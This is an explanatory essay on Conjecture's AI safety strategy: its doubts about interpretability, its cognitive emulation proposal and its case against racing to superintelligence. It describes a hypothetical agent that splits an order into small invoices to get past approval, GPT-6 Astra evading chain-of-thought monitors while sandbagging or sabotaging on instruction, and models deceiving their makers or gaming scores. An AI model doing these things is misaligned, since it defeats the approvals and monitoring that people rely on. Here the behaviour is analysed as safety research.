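The founders still expected interpretability to be part of a new, more unified research plan. They said the interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in the six months before that, thanks to shorter projects. Their view changed most on coordination, meaning efforts to get AI companies and researchers to put safety first. They had dismissed it as hopeless in March but were now working on it directly.

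Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that he agreed with the main points and didn't think Conjecture had got to "the hard core of alignment" either. But he found it encouraging that interpretability still had so many easy questions. He thought he could probably spend a day on one and find something worth a rough blog post. He strongly supported the plan to publish unfinished work, and said Conjecture was well placed to do it because most of its staff didn't need academic careers. Academics often keep partial results quiet because their work becomes harder to publish if a rival publishes first.

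Another reader asked for examples of research that had got to the hard core. Examples would have helped, because a standard that no existing work meets can't guide the choice of what to do next. Alex Flint, also a reader, observed that progress in alignment had usually come from staring at a problem for a long time, and asked how Conjecture chose what to study in a two-week sprint. The new approach's quick experiments suited the kind of work Nanda had in mind, but the founders were judging themselves by whether they had solved a much deeper problem.

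### Why Leahy stopped relying on interpretability

Leahy explained his doubts in a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March 2023, after Conjecture had begun its new plan. He summarised the talk that August in *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*. One technical barrier he described was that an AGI would keep learning after its release and would do much of its thinking outside its own network, in notes, programs and other systems. People would have to understand those too to predict what it would do.

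An AI agent that handles a firm's purchases might keep notes on what works, including that invoices below £5,000 go through without a manager's approval. A month later, another copy of the agent could read the note and split a £20,000 order into five invoices. A researcher who had thoroughly examined the original network would have found no plan for evading approval, because the plan depends on the note and the firm's rules.

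One reader objected that fetching information from outside is slow, so an AGI would improve its own network instead. Leahy strongly disagreed but accepted that he might be wrong. Developers now routinely give models notes, tools and other programs to work with, which supports his view more than the reader's. Another reader argued that a language model's environment is just its text. Leahy replied that he was talking about more general systems than language models, which he described as simulators, citing janus.

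The political barrier was that companies had little incentive to accept monitoring or give up a gain in capabilities, and would probably use most discoveries about how networks work to build more powerful ones. Leahy called the work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic brilliant but extremely early, and thought that for the time being it did more to make AI companies look safe than to reduce the danger. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that interpretability research tries to serve too many purposes at once and could speed up capabilities. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* also lists capability gains among the field's risks.

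Together with the founders' short timelines, these points make a case against depending on interpretability. If AGI might arrive within five years, there was little time to extend interpretability from small models to very large ones, and Conjecture's researchers couldn't yet be sure they had found the features of a six-layer model. Even a full account of a system's weights would leave out what it learned later. A capable AI might find ways around the tools, as Conjecture had warned in an earlier post, and even if the tools worked, a company might ignore the results. So anyone who waited for AGI before trying to understand it would probably be too late.

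Interpretability researchers replied that understanding a network was at least possible. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the speaker described how he had studied a model's weights and worked out an algorithm based on trigonometry that the model had learned without being taught it. He also argued that researchers can't tell whether a model is aligned without understanding its thinking. For example, one model might behave well because it follows instructions and another because it detects that it is being tested, and their answers could look the same.

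They were open about how much work remained. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, said that the field's value for safety increasingly seemed to depend on solving superposition. The introduction to another talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, acknowledged that the entire project might be doomed. Both speakers argued, roughly, that researchers must somehow find out what a model is really doing and that looking inside is the most direct way to try, but neither promised that the tools would be ready in time.

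Leahy's technical argument is strong against trying to prove an AGI safe by studying its weights alone, but weaker against using interpretability alongside other checks, such as reading the purchasing agent's notes. Conjecture's decision is also harder to defend because of its timing. Its sparse autoencoder report came out only weeks after the founders had judged their interpretability work harshly, and other groups were soon getting much better results with the method. Researchers did not yet know whether the method would make AGI any safer, but the same was true of Conjecture's new plan, cognitive emulation.

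## Cognitive emulation: the proposal and its objections

Conjecture published its new plan on 25 February 2023. It now wanted to build systems whose abilities people could limit in advance, then use them to speed up the remaining alignment research, rather than align an AGI directly. The post was short and gave almost no technical details, because Conjecture didn't want to help the companies racing to build AGI. Readers spent the next few months asking what the plan involved, and Leahy gave the fullest answers in interviews.

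### What Conjecture proposed

Conjecture wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", an approach it called cognitive emulation, or CoEm. An emulator is a program that makes one machine behave like another, as when a laptop runs games for an old console. Conjecture similarly wanted to reproduce the steps of human reasoning, and didn't mind whether a neural network or ordinary code carried out each one. It didn't claim to have invented the idea, and named Chris Olah and the research group Ought among those who had proposed similar ones.

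Conjecture used "Magic" to mean computation that works although nobody understands how. Most machine learning is magic in this sense, and so is much human intuition. Conjecture didn't expect to eliminate it entirely, but wanted to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. It compared this to Rust, a programming language that prevents certain memory errors by default. Programmers can switch off the protection for part of a program, but they have to mark that part "unsafe", so a reviewer knows where to look.

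Suppose an insurer wants to automate its decisions on claims. It could give each customer's letter to a large language model and accept its decision. Under Conjecture's approach, the model might only read the letter and fill in a form with the date, the kind of damage and the cost. Ordinary code would then compare the form with the policy. Only the model's reading of the letter would be opaque, and anyone who doubted a decision could check the form against the letter.

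Conjecture cared most about boundedness, which means that people can say before running a system what it will not be able to do. An engineer can say, for example, that a crane won't be able to lift more than five tonnes. Nobody can know such limits in advance for a large language model, because testers who fail to find an ability haven't shown that it is absent. People were still discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release.

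Conjecture wanted to limit systems to roughly human ability because society has long experience of managing people. Laws, contracts and audits rely on nobody involved being vastly more capable than everyone else. Conjecture's suggested test for a CoEm was whether it could replace the people in any arrangement without much change in how the arrangement works. The company claimed only that we know much more about how people go wrong, not that people are especially safe.

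Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) added four design rules. The company would build libraries of small automated routines instead of making one model ever larger. It would keep a person in charge rather than build autonomous agents. It would divide human reasoning into explicit parts and use the most specialised model or program that could do each part. It would not let training determine all of a system's behaviour, because nobody would then know what goals the system had. The company accepted that the result would be less powerful than superintelligence, which it thought nobody could build safely out of autonomous black boxes.

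Leahy compared a CoEm with GPT-4 in *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), an interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast. If a user asks GPT-4 why it wrote a program in a certain way, it gives a plausible explanation. If the user deletes that and asks again, it may give a completely different one, so there is no reason to think that either describes what happened. A CoEm would provide a record of the evidence and reasoning that actually led to the program, and the user could ask what any step was based on.

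Leahy said that such a system would not be aligned. If you asked an aligned system to shoot you in the foot, he said, it would refuse and bring you flowers, but a CoEm would take off the whole leg. Conjecture hoped to replace the danger of AI whose goals are unknown with the more familiar danger of people using a powerful tool badly.

### How it differs from similar ideas

Whole-brain emulation would copy a particular person's brain in enough detail for a computer to run it. The economist Robin Hanson calls such copies "ems". You might trust one because you trust the person and the copying process, but nobody would understand the copy any better than the original brain. Conjecture wanted a system it could understand, and had no plans to simulate neurons.

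Process supervision trains a language model by scoring each step of its reasoning as well as its final answer, so a model that reaches the right answer by a bad argument scores poorly. This can improve the steps the model writes, but one large network still produces all of them, and the training does not limit what that network can do. Conjecture wanted to give different steps to different components and limit what each one could do.

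Other researchers read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. This is better evidence than an explanation the model gives afterwards, because the chain of thought influences what the model writes next. But the model also computes a great deal inside its network between words, so the text may leave out something important.

### Written reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to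 do badly on an evaluation without being caught, the monitors didn't notice. It could also sometimes evade them when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found that monitorability was lower for most lengths of output, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI added that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, so evasion may work only on tasks that need little written reasoning. It also judged Astra better aligned than Sol: in a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the flagging system relied partly on the chain of thought, some of that drop may be because Astra revealed less there.

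The results support Leahy's warning that readable reasoning may not fully explain what a model is doing. They also suggest that legibility will not improve by itself as models get better. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes another worry, about looped transformers, which pass the same information through a network's layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

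None of this shows that cognitive emulation would work. Conjecture also planned to use language models, and a component that can shape what it writes could mislead the people reading the trace. Giving each component a small job would help, since a model that only copies a date from a letter has little opportunity to mislead readers and is easy to check.

### Whether anyone can align a black box in time

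Conjecture argued that nobody would learn to align black-box AGI before someone built it, so people should build bounded systems, which would be safer. It thought this was possible because people could divide human reasoning into steps they can check, and combine safe components into a safe whole. It also expected the result to be useful enough for people to choose it over a black box. Critics questioned every part of this argument.

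Leahy's evidence for the first claim was that the people who built language models couldn't explain or reliably control them. He pointed out that OpenAI had tried hard to stop ChatGPT from saying certain things, and users had found ways around this within hours. He didn't think the problem was impossible. He guessed that if the world's best physicists worked on neural networks instead of string theory, they might understand the networks in about ten years. But he expected companies to build powerful, unaligned agents within the next couple of years unless something slowed them down.

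One reader of Conjecture's proposal thought it somewhat more promising to study how black boxes work, or to train them to behave well without fully understanding them. He conceded that someone should perhaps try something else, since many people were already doing both. Training has improved since then, and OpenAI reports that Astra is much harder to trick into breaking its rules than Sol was. But good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if the model can tell when to hide something, and OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

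The main disagreement is therefore about whether steady improvement will be enough by the time AI becomes too powerful to correct. Even if Leahy was right that it won't be, that doesn't mean Conjecture could build an alternative any sooner, and having less time makes it harder to justify starting on a new kind of AI.

### Whether bounded systems are safer

Limiting a system's ability does not limit its speed or the number of copies. One reader argued that a single human-level system running at human speed would be no more useful than a new employee. The reader added that a thousand of them running a thousand times faster would be very useful, but they would be a completely different system, and we could learn little about it from our experience with individual people.

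Leahy wanted a CoEm to give its user something like a thousand human-level minds, rather than one mind a thousand times cleverer. If the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann could not have invented a technology, a CoEm shouldn't be able to either. But in the same interview he said that a thousand sociopathic von Neumanns would probably be enough to destroy the world, or at least to start a world war. On his view, then, a CoEm would be safe because it would have no personality or goals and would only supply reasoning for a person who decided what to do with it, not because its ability would be human-level.

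Much therefore depends on whether designers can separate human reasoning from human motives. Conjecture expected that they could mostly leave out emotions, values and desires, but gave no evidence. Conjecture had also written that people are fairly easy to direct towards new goals. In *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, three readers asked how you would change the goals of a neighbour as clever and powerful as you. You might pay him to act differently, but he would still want the same things. Leahy's later description partly answers this, because a system without goals has none to change. But it also makes the comparison with people less useful, since nobody has experience of managing people who have no goals.

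The same three readers doubted that understanding a system would let people predict what it could do later. Someone who completely understood a two-year-old's brain, they wrote, might still be unable to predict what that person could do at thirty. A CoEm that learns would pose the same problem. Another reader pointed out that nobody knows the upper limit of human ability. People were bad at arithmetic until someone invented place-value numerals, and then became surprisingly good at it. So a limit at "human level" is vague unless it also covers the tools and methods the system can use.

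Society might not cope as easily as Conjecture hoped, either. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* (2023) argues that many institutions depend on human slowness in ways that nobody planned. For example, a large protest takes time to organise, which gives an authoritarian government a chance to suppress it while it is small. If assistants could coordinate thousands of people in minutes, such a government might be much less stable. That might be good, but nobody could predict such a large change from experience. Another reader questioned whether we are good at managing human-level systems at all, since companies run by people had started the AI race. A third replied that food companies at least no longer knowingly put poison in their products, as some had in Victorian times.

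Removing the limits might also be easy. Kristian Freed's *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* (April 2023) quotes Leahy as saying that someone could probably make a CoEm superhuman just by "changing variables". In the interview where he said this, Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023), Leahy added that the safety argument would then fail and people would die. He told Clearer Thinking that breaking the safety rules would often make such a system more powerful, so its makers would need the kind of security governments use for weapons. This explains why Conjecture kept its methods secret, which had puzzled one reader who thought everyone should have a way to control AI. But Freed pointed out that, with the methods secret, outsiders would have to take the system's safety on trust, as they do with a black box.

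### Dividing human reasoning into steps

Leahy's best argument for this was about how people build complicated things. He admitted that he didn't really know how his computer worked, but he could read the operating system's code, study the physics of transistors and ask the engineers about their designs. Thousands of people had built the machine together, so they must have been able to explain their parts to each other, and no step required an idea beyond human understanding.

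He thought this limits how complicated human science can be. When someone has a hunch, their brain may be doing something extremely complicated, but they can only share the result in words, diagrams or equations, which carry far less information. People can also keep only about seven things in mind at once, and need paper for long sums. Leahy concluded that much of human thinking takes place outside the brain, in tools and institutions, and that those parts must be simple enough to copy.

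Greenberg objected that scientists often follow a hunch they can't explain, and find reasons for it only when they have to convince others. Leahy largely agreed. He guessed that reproducing human intuition in a form people could understand would take about 50 years of research, and proposed using large language models for intuition in the meantime. A reader of the original proposal, a reasonably good chess player, made the same point about Conjecture's own example. He looked only a few moves ahead, no further than he had as a beginner. He had improved mostly by practicing until he had an intuition about which moves looked good, and he couldn't put that intuition into words. He thought AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself, played much as he did. So a system that was good at chess for human reasons might have quite a lot of magic in it.

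Leahy's argument is more convincing about checking ideas than about having them. Engineers can explain a finished computer, but that doesn't show that anyone could write down the steps by which they thought of it. This may not matter for safety, as long as a language model only suggests ideas and people or simple programs can check them. As Freed noted, checking a proof is often easier than finding one. But some results are also hard to check, and a trace is of little use if it is too long for anyone to read. Leahy acknowledged that tracing every decision behind his computer would take a massive amount of work.

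### A task in twenty steps

Suppose a town council wants to know whether an old steel bridge can carry a new, heavier bus, and gives the question to a hypothetical CoEm. The system works in 20 steps:

- **Steps 1 to 4:** It finds the bridge's drawings, the latest inspection report, the bus maker's specifications and the official safety rules.
- **Steps 5 to 9:** It reads off the length of the span, the size of the beams, the type of steel, the depth of the rust and the weight on each axle.
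- **Steps 10 to 15:** It subtracts the rust from the beams, calculates their remaining strength, finds the worst place for the bus to stand, calculates the load there, adds the weight of the road and applies the safety margin.
- **Steps 16 to 18:** It compares the load with the strength of the beams, then checks the bolts and the supports.
- **Steps 19 and 20:** It writes its conclusion and lists the evidence.

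A language model reads the documents and ordinary code does the calculations. If the model reads 8 millimetres of rust as 3, the council's engineer can click on that number, see the page it came from and correct it. If a black box gave her only a final answer, she would have to redo most of the work to find the mistake.

But every step has to be right, so small error rates compound. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is the product of the steps' reliabilities, as in Conjecture's calculation about keeping secrets.

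| Reliability of each step | All 20 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |

At 95 percent reliability per step, the council would get a faultless analysis about one time in three. To produce a faultless analysis 99 times out of 100, the system could make only one error in about 2,000 steps.

Checking each step makes the whole task much more reliable. Suppose each step is 95 percent reliable, and a checker corrects nine out of ten errors without adding any of its own. Each step is then 99.5 percent reliable, and the whole task succeeds about 90 percent of the time. But if the checker is a copy of the model that made the mistake, it may misread the same smudged figure in the same way. Readable steps are most valuable here, because they let people and different kinds of software do the checking.

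### Safe components in an unsafe system

Even if every step were perfectly reliable, the limits on each component might not limit the whole system. Suppose the council also wants to ensure that its software can't rank its 500 employees for dismissal. One component can compare only two employees' records at a time and identify which of them did more work. An inspector examining this component will find that it can't rank 500 people.

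A few lines of code can now run the component on every pair of employees, which takes 500 × 499 ÷ 2 = 124,750 comparisons, and rank all 500 by how often each comes out ahead. The ability to rank everyone, which the component lacked, came from repeating a simple step and storing the results, so inspecting the component alone would not have revealed it.

Leahy was aware of this. He was particularly worried about AutoGPT, a program that runs a language model in a loop. The user gives the model a goal, and the model chooses a first action, such as a web search, reads the result and decides what to do next, saving notes for later. He told Clearer Thinking that if someone put a CoEm in such a loop and told it to build nanotechnology, the limits would no longer hold and people would die. Freed thought that a CoEm looked rather similar to AutoGPT, since both would multiply the abilities of whatever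 model was inside them. Another reader wrote that dividing a system into components doesn't by itself make it understandable or easy to control, and that the designers would have to show that their particular system had these properties.

To limit what the whole system can do, designers would need rules for how its components work together. They could limit how often each one runs, what it can remember and what it can pass to the others, and forbid the system from writing new components. Conjecture's rule against autonomous agents was a start, but the company never published a way to work out a whole system's limits from those of its parts. No method could do this for every possible program, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general way to predict whether a program will stop. Programs with a fixed number of steps are much easier to predict, but they are less useful.

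### Whether it could compete

Conjecture admitted that its approach was slower, and illustrated this with chess. IBM's Deep Blue relied on a lot of hand-programmed knowledge. AlphaZero needed much less of it and played far better. Conjecture preferred a slower path because it would be safer, but companies in a race would draw the opposite lesson from the example.

One reader thought that Conjecture's plan resembled what AI researchers had tried, with little success, before they switched to deep learning. Unlike those researchers, Conjecture had the advantage of being able to use language models for the parts of reasoning that nobody could program, but this made it dependent on the technology it was trying to replace. Whenever the models improved, a competitor could get the same improvement without the extra work of making each step readable.

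Another reader estimated that the project would take 10 to 15 years, while AI would become catastrophically dangerous in about five. He thought that finishing in two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people, and that Conjecture had only a handful and perhaps a few million dollars. His estimate was probably too pessimistic, because it was partly based on the work needed to understand the brain's circuits, which Conjecture didn't intend to copy. But his complaint that Conjecture hadn't explained who would secure the time it needed was fair. A third reader thought that a small company should make things other safety researchers could use, as Conjecture had done with its interpretability work, and that cognitive emulation would be worth little to anyone unless Conjecture was extraordinarily successful.

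Leahy's answer was partly economic. According to Freed, Leahy said in the Future of Life Institute interview that he would use a working CoEm to produce huge amounts of value and offer people whatever they wanted if they agreed not to build AGI. He also expected Conjecture to work closely with governments to keep the system secure. Freed replied that this made Conjecture sound much like OpenAI and other companies that believed they should be the ones to build powerful AI, and warned that news of a successful new design would encourage others to copy it, perhaps without its safety limits.

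*Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, a post by three readers, asked whether the plan could work unless governments stopped everyone else from training black boxes. Conjecture thanked them and promised to post answers in the next couple of weeks. Someone later asked whether the post was still coming, and the thread shows no reply. The closest thing to an answer came in December 2024, when the company wrote that its plans assumed humanity would choose not to go straight for superintelligence. Cognitive emulation thus depended on the campaign against the AI race.

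### The roadmap for cognitive software

By then Conjecture was describing its work as software engineering. The roadmap that Leahy and Alfour published that month also appeared online as Conjecture's *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*. The roadmap defines cognitive software as programs for tasks that you could describe on a sheet of paper and give to an intern, but couldn't yet write in ordinary code.

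The title refers to three ideas. Software senescence occurs when a program becomes so complicated that its owners can hardly change it. As an example, Leahy and Alfour retold an anonymous former employee's account of the Oracle database, whose programmers had to run millions of tests whenever they changed a line. Leahy and Alfour thought this difficulty at least set a natural limit on the growth of bad software. AI has no such limit, because developers can make a model more capable by adding data without understanding the model any better. They called the result "algorithmic cancer", and applied the term to social media algorithms and the flood of low-quality AI content on the internet. Cognitive provenance means knowing what information went into a model and what general rules it learned from that information.

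They also argued that simple software makes people accountable. If a programmer wrote a line of code that made posts by an ethnic minority less visible, a court could find the line and the person responsible. If a neural network did the same, the company could blame the algorithm.

The roadmap has five phases, though Conjecture was already working on several of them at once:

1. **Infrastructure.** After almost two years of research, the team had found that poor tools slowed it down more than a lack of ideas. It therefore built Tactics, an online service that takes care of databases, logins and connections to language models.
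2. **A programming language.** CTAC, short for Cognitive Tactics, is a mixture of ordinary code and instructions to a language model. The model for it was Ltac, a language that helps people write mathematical proofs. Ltac has a command that tries a step and undoes it if it fails, and Conjecture wanted similar commands for AI. It also considered "reflect", which would make a program review its own recent actions, and "reify", which would turn a successful series of actions into a reusable program.
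3. **Horizontal scaling.** This means adding more tasks of about the same difficulty without making the whole system unmanageable.
4. **Vertical scaling.** This means making components that can do harder tasks, by teaching a model one piece of knowledge at a time and checking what else it learns from it.
5. **Cognitive emulation.** The last phase would combine all this into systems that reason as people do. One milestone would be to turn mathematicians' informal tricks for finding proofs into software.

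The roadmap is most convincing on horizontal scaling, because there it discusses a real system, Voyager, in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs that it can reuse in later ones. People can read the code, so the system learns new skills without becoming a larger black box. Conjecture proposed that people should review such code before it runs, watch it while it runs and study the record afterwards. It warned that a similar system with control of a whole computer would be unsafe by default. Voyager's code also became messier over time, so readable steps are evidently not enough to keep a system simple if nobody tidies the code. Its early programs were sensible, such as one for making a chest, but it later wrote a second version of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal.

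For vertical scaling, Conjecture imagined an "empty language model" that would first learn patterns of language and reasoning without any facts. Developers would then add only the facts they needed. It is far from clear that this is possible, because a model learns patterns from texts that are full of facts. One reader had nearly managed to make a small Google model forget who Michael Jordan was, which suggests how difficult it was to control even a single fact.

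### What Conjecture built and measured

Tactics was available for anyone to try when the roadmap came out. A user could write a single line asking a language model for "a random fluffy mammal" and immediately have a working service that other programs could call. CTAC was available through the same website, but Conjecture called it an early proof of concept, "far, far from feature complete". The company also said that it had built tools for examining a neural network while correcting its instructions, but that these tools were not ready for wider release. It had not built an empty language model, because this would have cost too much, and was instead working on ways to add knowledge to existing models. It claimed significant progress on this but gave no results.

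Other readers were disappointed. One thought the roadmap had "lost the plot" because so much of it was devoted to attacking AI art and coding assistants, when Conjecture had previously focused on the danger that AI might kill everyone.

There is no good evidence that Conjecture ever demonstrated a bounded system. The obvious test would have been to state in advance what a system could not do, then pay outsiders to try to make it do that. Conjecture published no such test, and no comparison between a CoEm and an ordinary language model on the same task. A March 2026 copy of its research page, kept in Longterm Wiki's *Research Publications*, lists four items under cognitive emulation, none of which reports a test of a CoEm: the original proposal, the introduction, the roadmap and the company's 2022 founding announcement.

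Tactics may well have saved programmers time, but it didn't make language models any easier to understand or limit. When a user asked for a fluffy mammal, for example, the program still relied on an opaque model to pick one.

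## The argument against racing to build superintelligence

Conjecture's technical plan depended on people choosing not to go straight for superintelligence, and its staff had been arguing for that choice since early 2023. That February, in Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), they warned safety researchers against making AI more powerful. Three days later, in Conjecture's *AGI in sight* (2023), they wrote that humanity was in the endgame for AGI and losing. Leahy, Alfour, Shimi, Chris Scammell and Andrea Miotti gathered their arguments in *The Compendium* in 2024, and in 2026 Leahy wrote an essay for people who hope to build a "safe" superintelligence. Together, these texts make one argument:

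1. Superintelligence may arrive within years.
2. Nobody knows how to control it.
3. Competition makes the companies building it less careful.
4. Companies that care about safety speed up the race by joining it.
5. Governments can stop the race by agreement.

If all of this is true, governments should ban superintelligence, and people who fear it should support a ban instead of trying to build it first. But if governments can't stop the race, someone who accepts the rest of the argument might reasonably want the most careful company to win.

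### How soon it might come

In *AGI in sight*, Conjecture's staff saw a significant probability of AGI in less than five years. They pointed to recent progress in game-playing agents, image generators, speech recognition and robots, and said they could think of no obstacle that would take more than six months of serious effort to overcome. They invited readers who disagreed to say so, but asked them not to name the obstacles.

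That request made the claim hard to test. One reader of *AGI in sight* bet that ten authors from leading machine-learning conferences could name more than ten different obstacles. Another replied that specialists may be right about the obstacles but wrong about how long they will last, and that even Google had not anticipated ChatGPT. A third, who had worked in AI on and off since 1979, knew of one serious obstacle and at first kept it secret, namely the limited ability of language models to act as agents. Companies have since made a lot of progress on that.

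In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Brockman had a commercial interest in making that claim, and AGI is not the same as superintelligence. Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build superintelligence.

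The argument doesn't require certainty about when superintelligence will arrive. Even a one in five chance of it arriving within five years would be a reason to start negotiating a treaty now, because negotiations could easily take most of that time and governments that waited for proof would probably be too late. If Newport is right, a narrow ban would do little harm, because it would forbid something these companies couldn't build anyway. Uncertainty is a better objection to a broad pause on AI research, which would do just as much harm if superintelligence were fifty years away.

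### What Conjecture's staff believed

In April 2023 Maris Sala surveyed Conjecture's employees, and Conjecture (2023) published the results in May. Twenty-three people responded, probably most of the staff, since the company's accounts show 25 employees that year.

| Question | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people fail to control AI and it causes human extinction or something similar | 22 | Median 70%, mean 59% |
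| Chance that AI causes this for any reason, including deliberate misuse | 22 | Median 80%, mean 71% |
| Year in which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived | 18 | Mostly 2030 or 2035 |

"Something similar" meant a permanent and severe loss of human power. Nobody put either risk below 10 percent. The questions about risk had no time limit, though Sala suspected people were thinking of roughly this century. The answers also took into account any good Conjecture's own work might do. Employees predicted the date of AGI using a form from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users expected AGI in 2031, and Sala thought this had probably influenced their answers.

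A reader of *Conjecture internal survey* pointed out that the results would look much the same whether or not the danger was real. The reader recalled that Leahy put the chance of disaster at about 90 percent, and people who join a company tend to share its leader's views. In a much larger survey that year, 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Even among leaders in AI safety and related fields, the median estimate in February 2026 was 25 percent by 2100.

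The survey is therefore good evidence of what Conjecture's staff sincerely believed, but it does little to show that they were right. Their argument also works with much lower risk estimates, since Conjecture used a 10 percent risk of catastrophe as its threshold for opposing faster progress.

### Whether anyone can control it

Conjecture drew its evidence for the second premise from existing systems. Language models made things up, and nobody knew how to stop this reliably. Programs that developers had trained to maximise a score sometimes found bizarre ways of doing it, such as breaking the simulation they ran in.

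One reader of *AGI in sight* objected that models gave false and inconsistent answers mostly because their abilities were limited. The reader argued that models often failed to predict which answers people would rate highly, but were getting better at this as they became smarter. The same reader agreed, however, that RLHF was obviously inadequate for really powerful models, because it couldn't restrain a model that was deceiving its makers and people would eventually be unable to judge the consequences of what a model proposed.

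A more hopeful view is that companies will learn to control AI by working on frontier models. In the discussion of Leahy's *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, a reader argued that GPT-3.5 was much more useful than GPT-3 because OpenAI had used RLHF to direct it. On this view, a company that wants AI to achieve anything has to solve safety in the process.

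In reply, Leahy's essay argues that even a team with a research plan that really would lead to a controllable superintelligence would first find out how to build an uncontrolled one, because that is vastly easier and requires much of the same knowledge. The team might then build one by accident, or someone might leave and build one elsewhere. According to a reader's summary, the team could avoid this only through absolute secrecy, a method with no technical overlap with unsafe AI, or a global ban already in force. Leahy concluded that the ban had to come first. The GPT example supports him on the order of events, since OpenAI had GPT-3 before the more obedient GPT-3.5.

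An employee of a frontier AI company, repeating their argument from *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), replied that the world could survive an unsafe superintelligence if safe ones had far more computing power and used some of it for defence. Other readers answered that attacking can be much easier than defending, and that an AI with very little computing power might still help someone obtain and release smallpox. The unsafe system could also be the company's own best model, running on the company's chips and hiding its aims. The employee said that the company monitored its models and worked with outside evaluators, but declined to debate an outside expert who would not know the details. This leaves a gap in the argument, because safe systems can only be in the majority if the company can tell which ones are safe.

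### Why competition makes companies less careful

Conjecture called the race the "worst game of chicken ever". Its staff had often heard people argue that "we" should build AGI before an authoritarian country or a less careful company did. This reasoning can lead people to race even if they would all prefer not to.

Suppose two companies each think there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if they build superintelligence first, and a 30 percent chance if the other does, because each trusts itself more. If both wait until they understand it better, the risk is 5 percent. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each puts the risk at 25 percent:

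| | The rival waits | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The company waits** | 5% | 30% |
| **The company races** | 20% | 25% |

A company that expects its rival to race should race too, and both then face a risk of 25 percent, instead of the 5 percent they would face if both waited. But if there is more than a one in four chance that the rival will wait, the company should wait. If winning would also bring money and power for which the company would accept 10 percentage points of extra risk, it should wait only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the rival will wait. If the prize were worth more than 15 points, the company would race whatever its rival did, so somebody would have to stop both.

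Which remedy would work depends on what the companies want. Leahy and Alfour claimed in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) that many heads of AI companies said privately that a saner world would stop AGI progress. If so, an agreement might be enough to stop them, provided each company could verify that the others were complying. But Conjecture's leaders also believed that these companies' founders had always wanted to build superintelligence, in which case governments would have to force them to stop.

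Competition can also reward safety, because customers want products they can rely on. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* partly agrees but warns that markets and institutions adapt more slowly than the technology changes. A researcher who replied to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* had not seen the strong incentives to advance capabilities that Conjecture described, either at the academic centre CHAI or on DeepMind's alignment team. But both groups specialised in safety, so their experience is weak evidence about a whole company under commercial pressure. Events at OpenAI better support Conjecture's argument. Common Dreams quotes Altman as saying in September 2026, the same week OpenAI released Astra, that "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security".

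### Whether careful companies make things better

Conjecture argued that people who saw a serious risk of catastrophe should demand much stronger evidence before speeding up AI to make it safer, though it did not say that nobody should ever do so. It also rejected two common excuses for speeding up AI. One was that other people would soon do the same work anyway. EleutherAI had relied partly on this argument in 2021, when some of Conjecture's founders were copying GPT-3.

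The other excuse was about overhangs, which build up when people don't use abilities that the technology already makes possible, and which can lead to a sudden jump when they start. Paul Christiano had argued that holding back investment would mean faster growth later, from a lower starting point, and that this would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. The value of the remaining delay depends on how people use it. A sudden jump would leave them less time to study dangerous systems, but a delay might give governments time to agree on rules.

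*In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve* defends acceleration with the example of John von Neumann, who helped build the atomic bomb and later promoted nuclear deterrence. The example is not very reassuring, since deterrence addressed a danger that the bomb had created, and it worked only because governments could control their own weapons.

Some people want to speed up only the abilities that would help AI do safety research, such as reasoning about philosophical questions. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* warns that the weaknesses that limit AI at safety research probably also hold back AI research in general, so fixing them would speed up everything.

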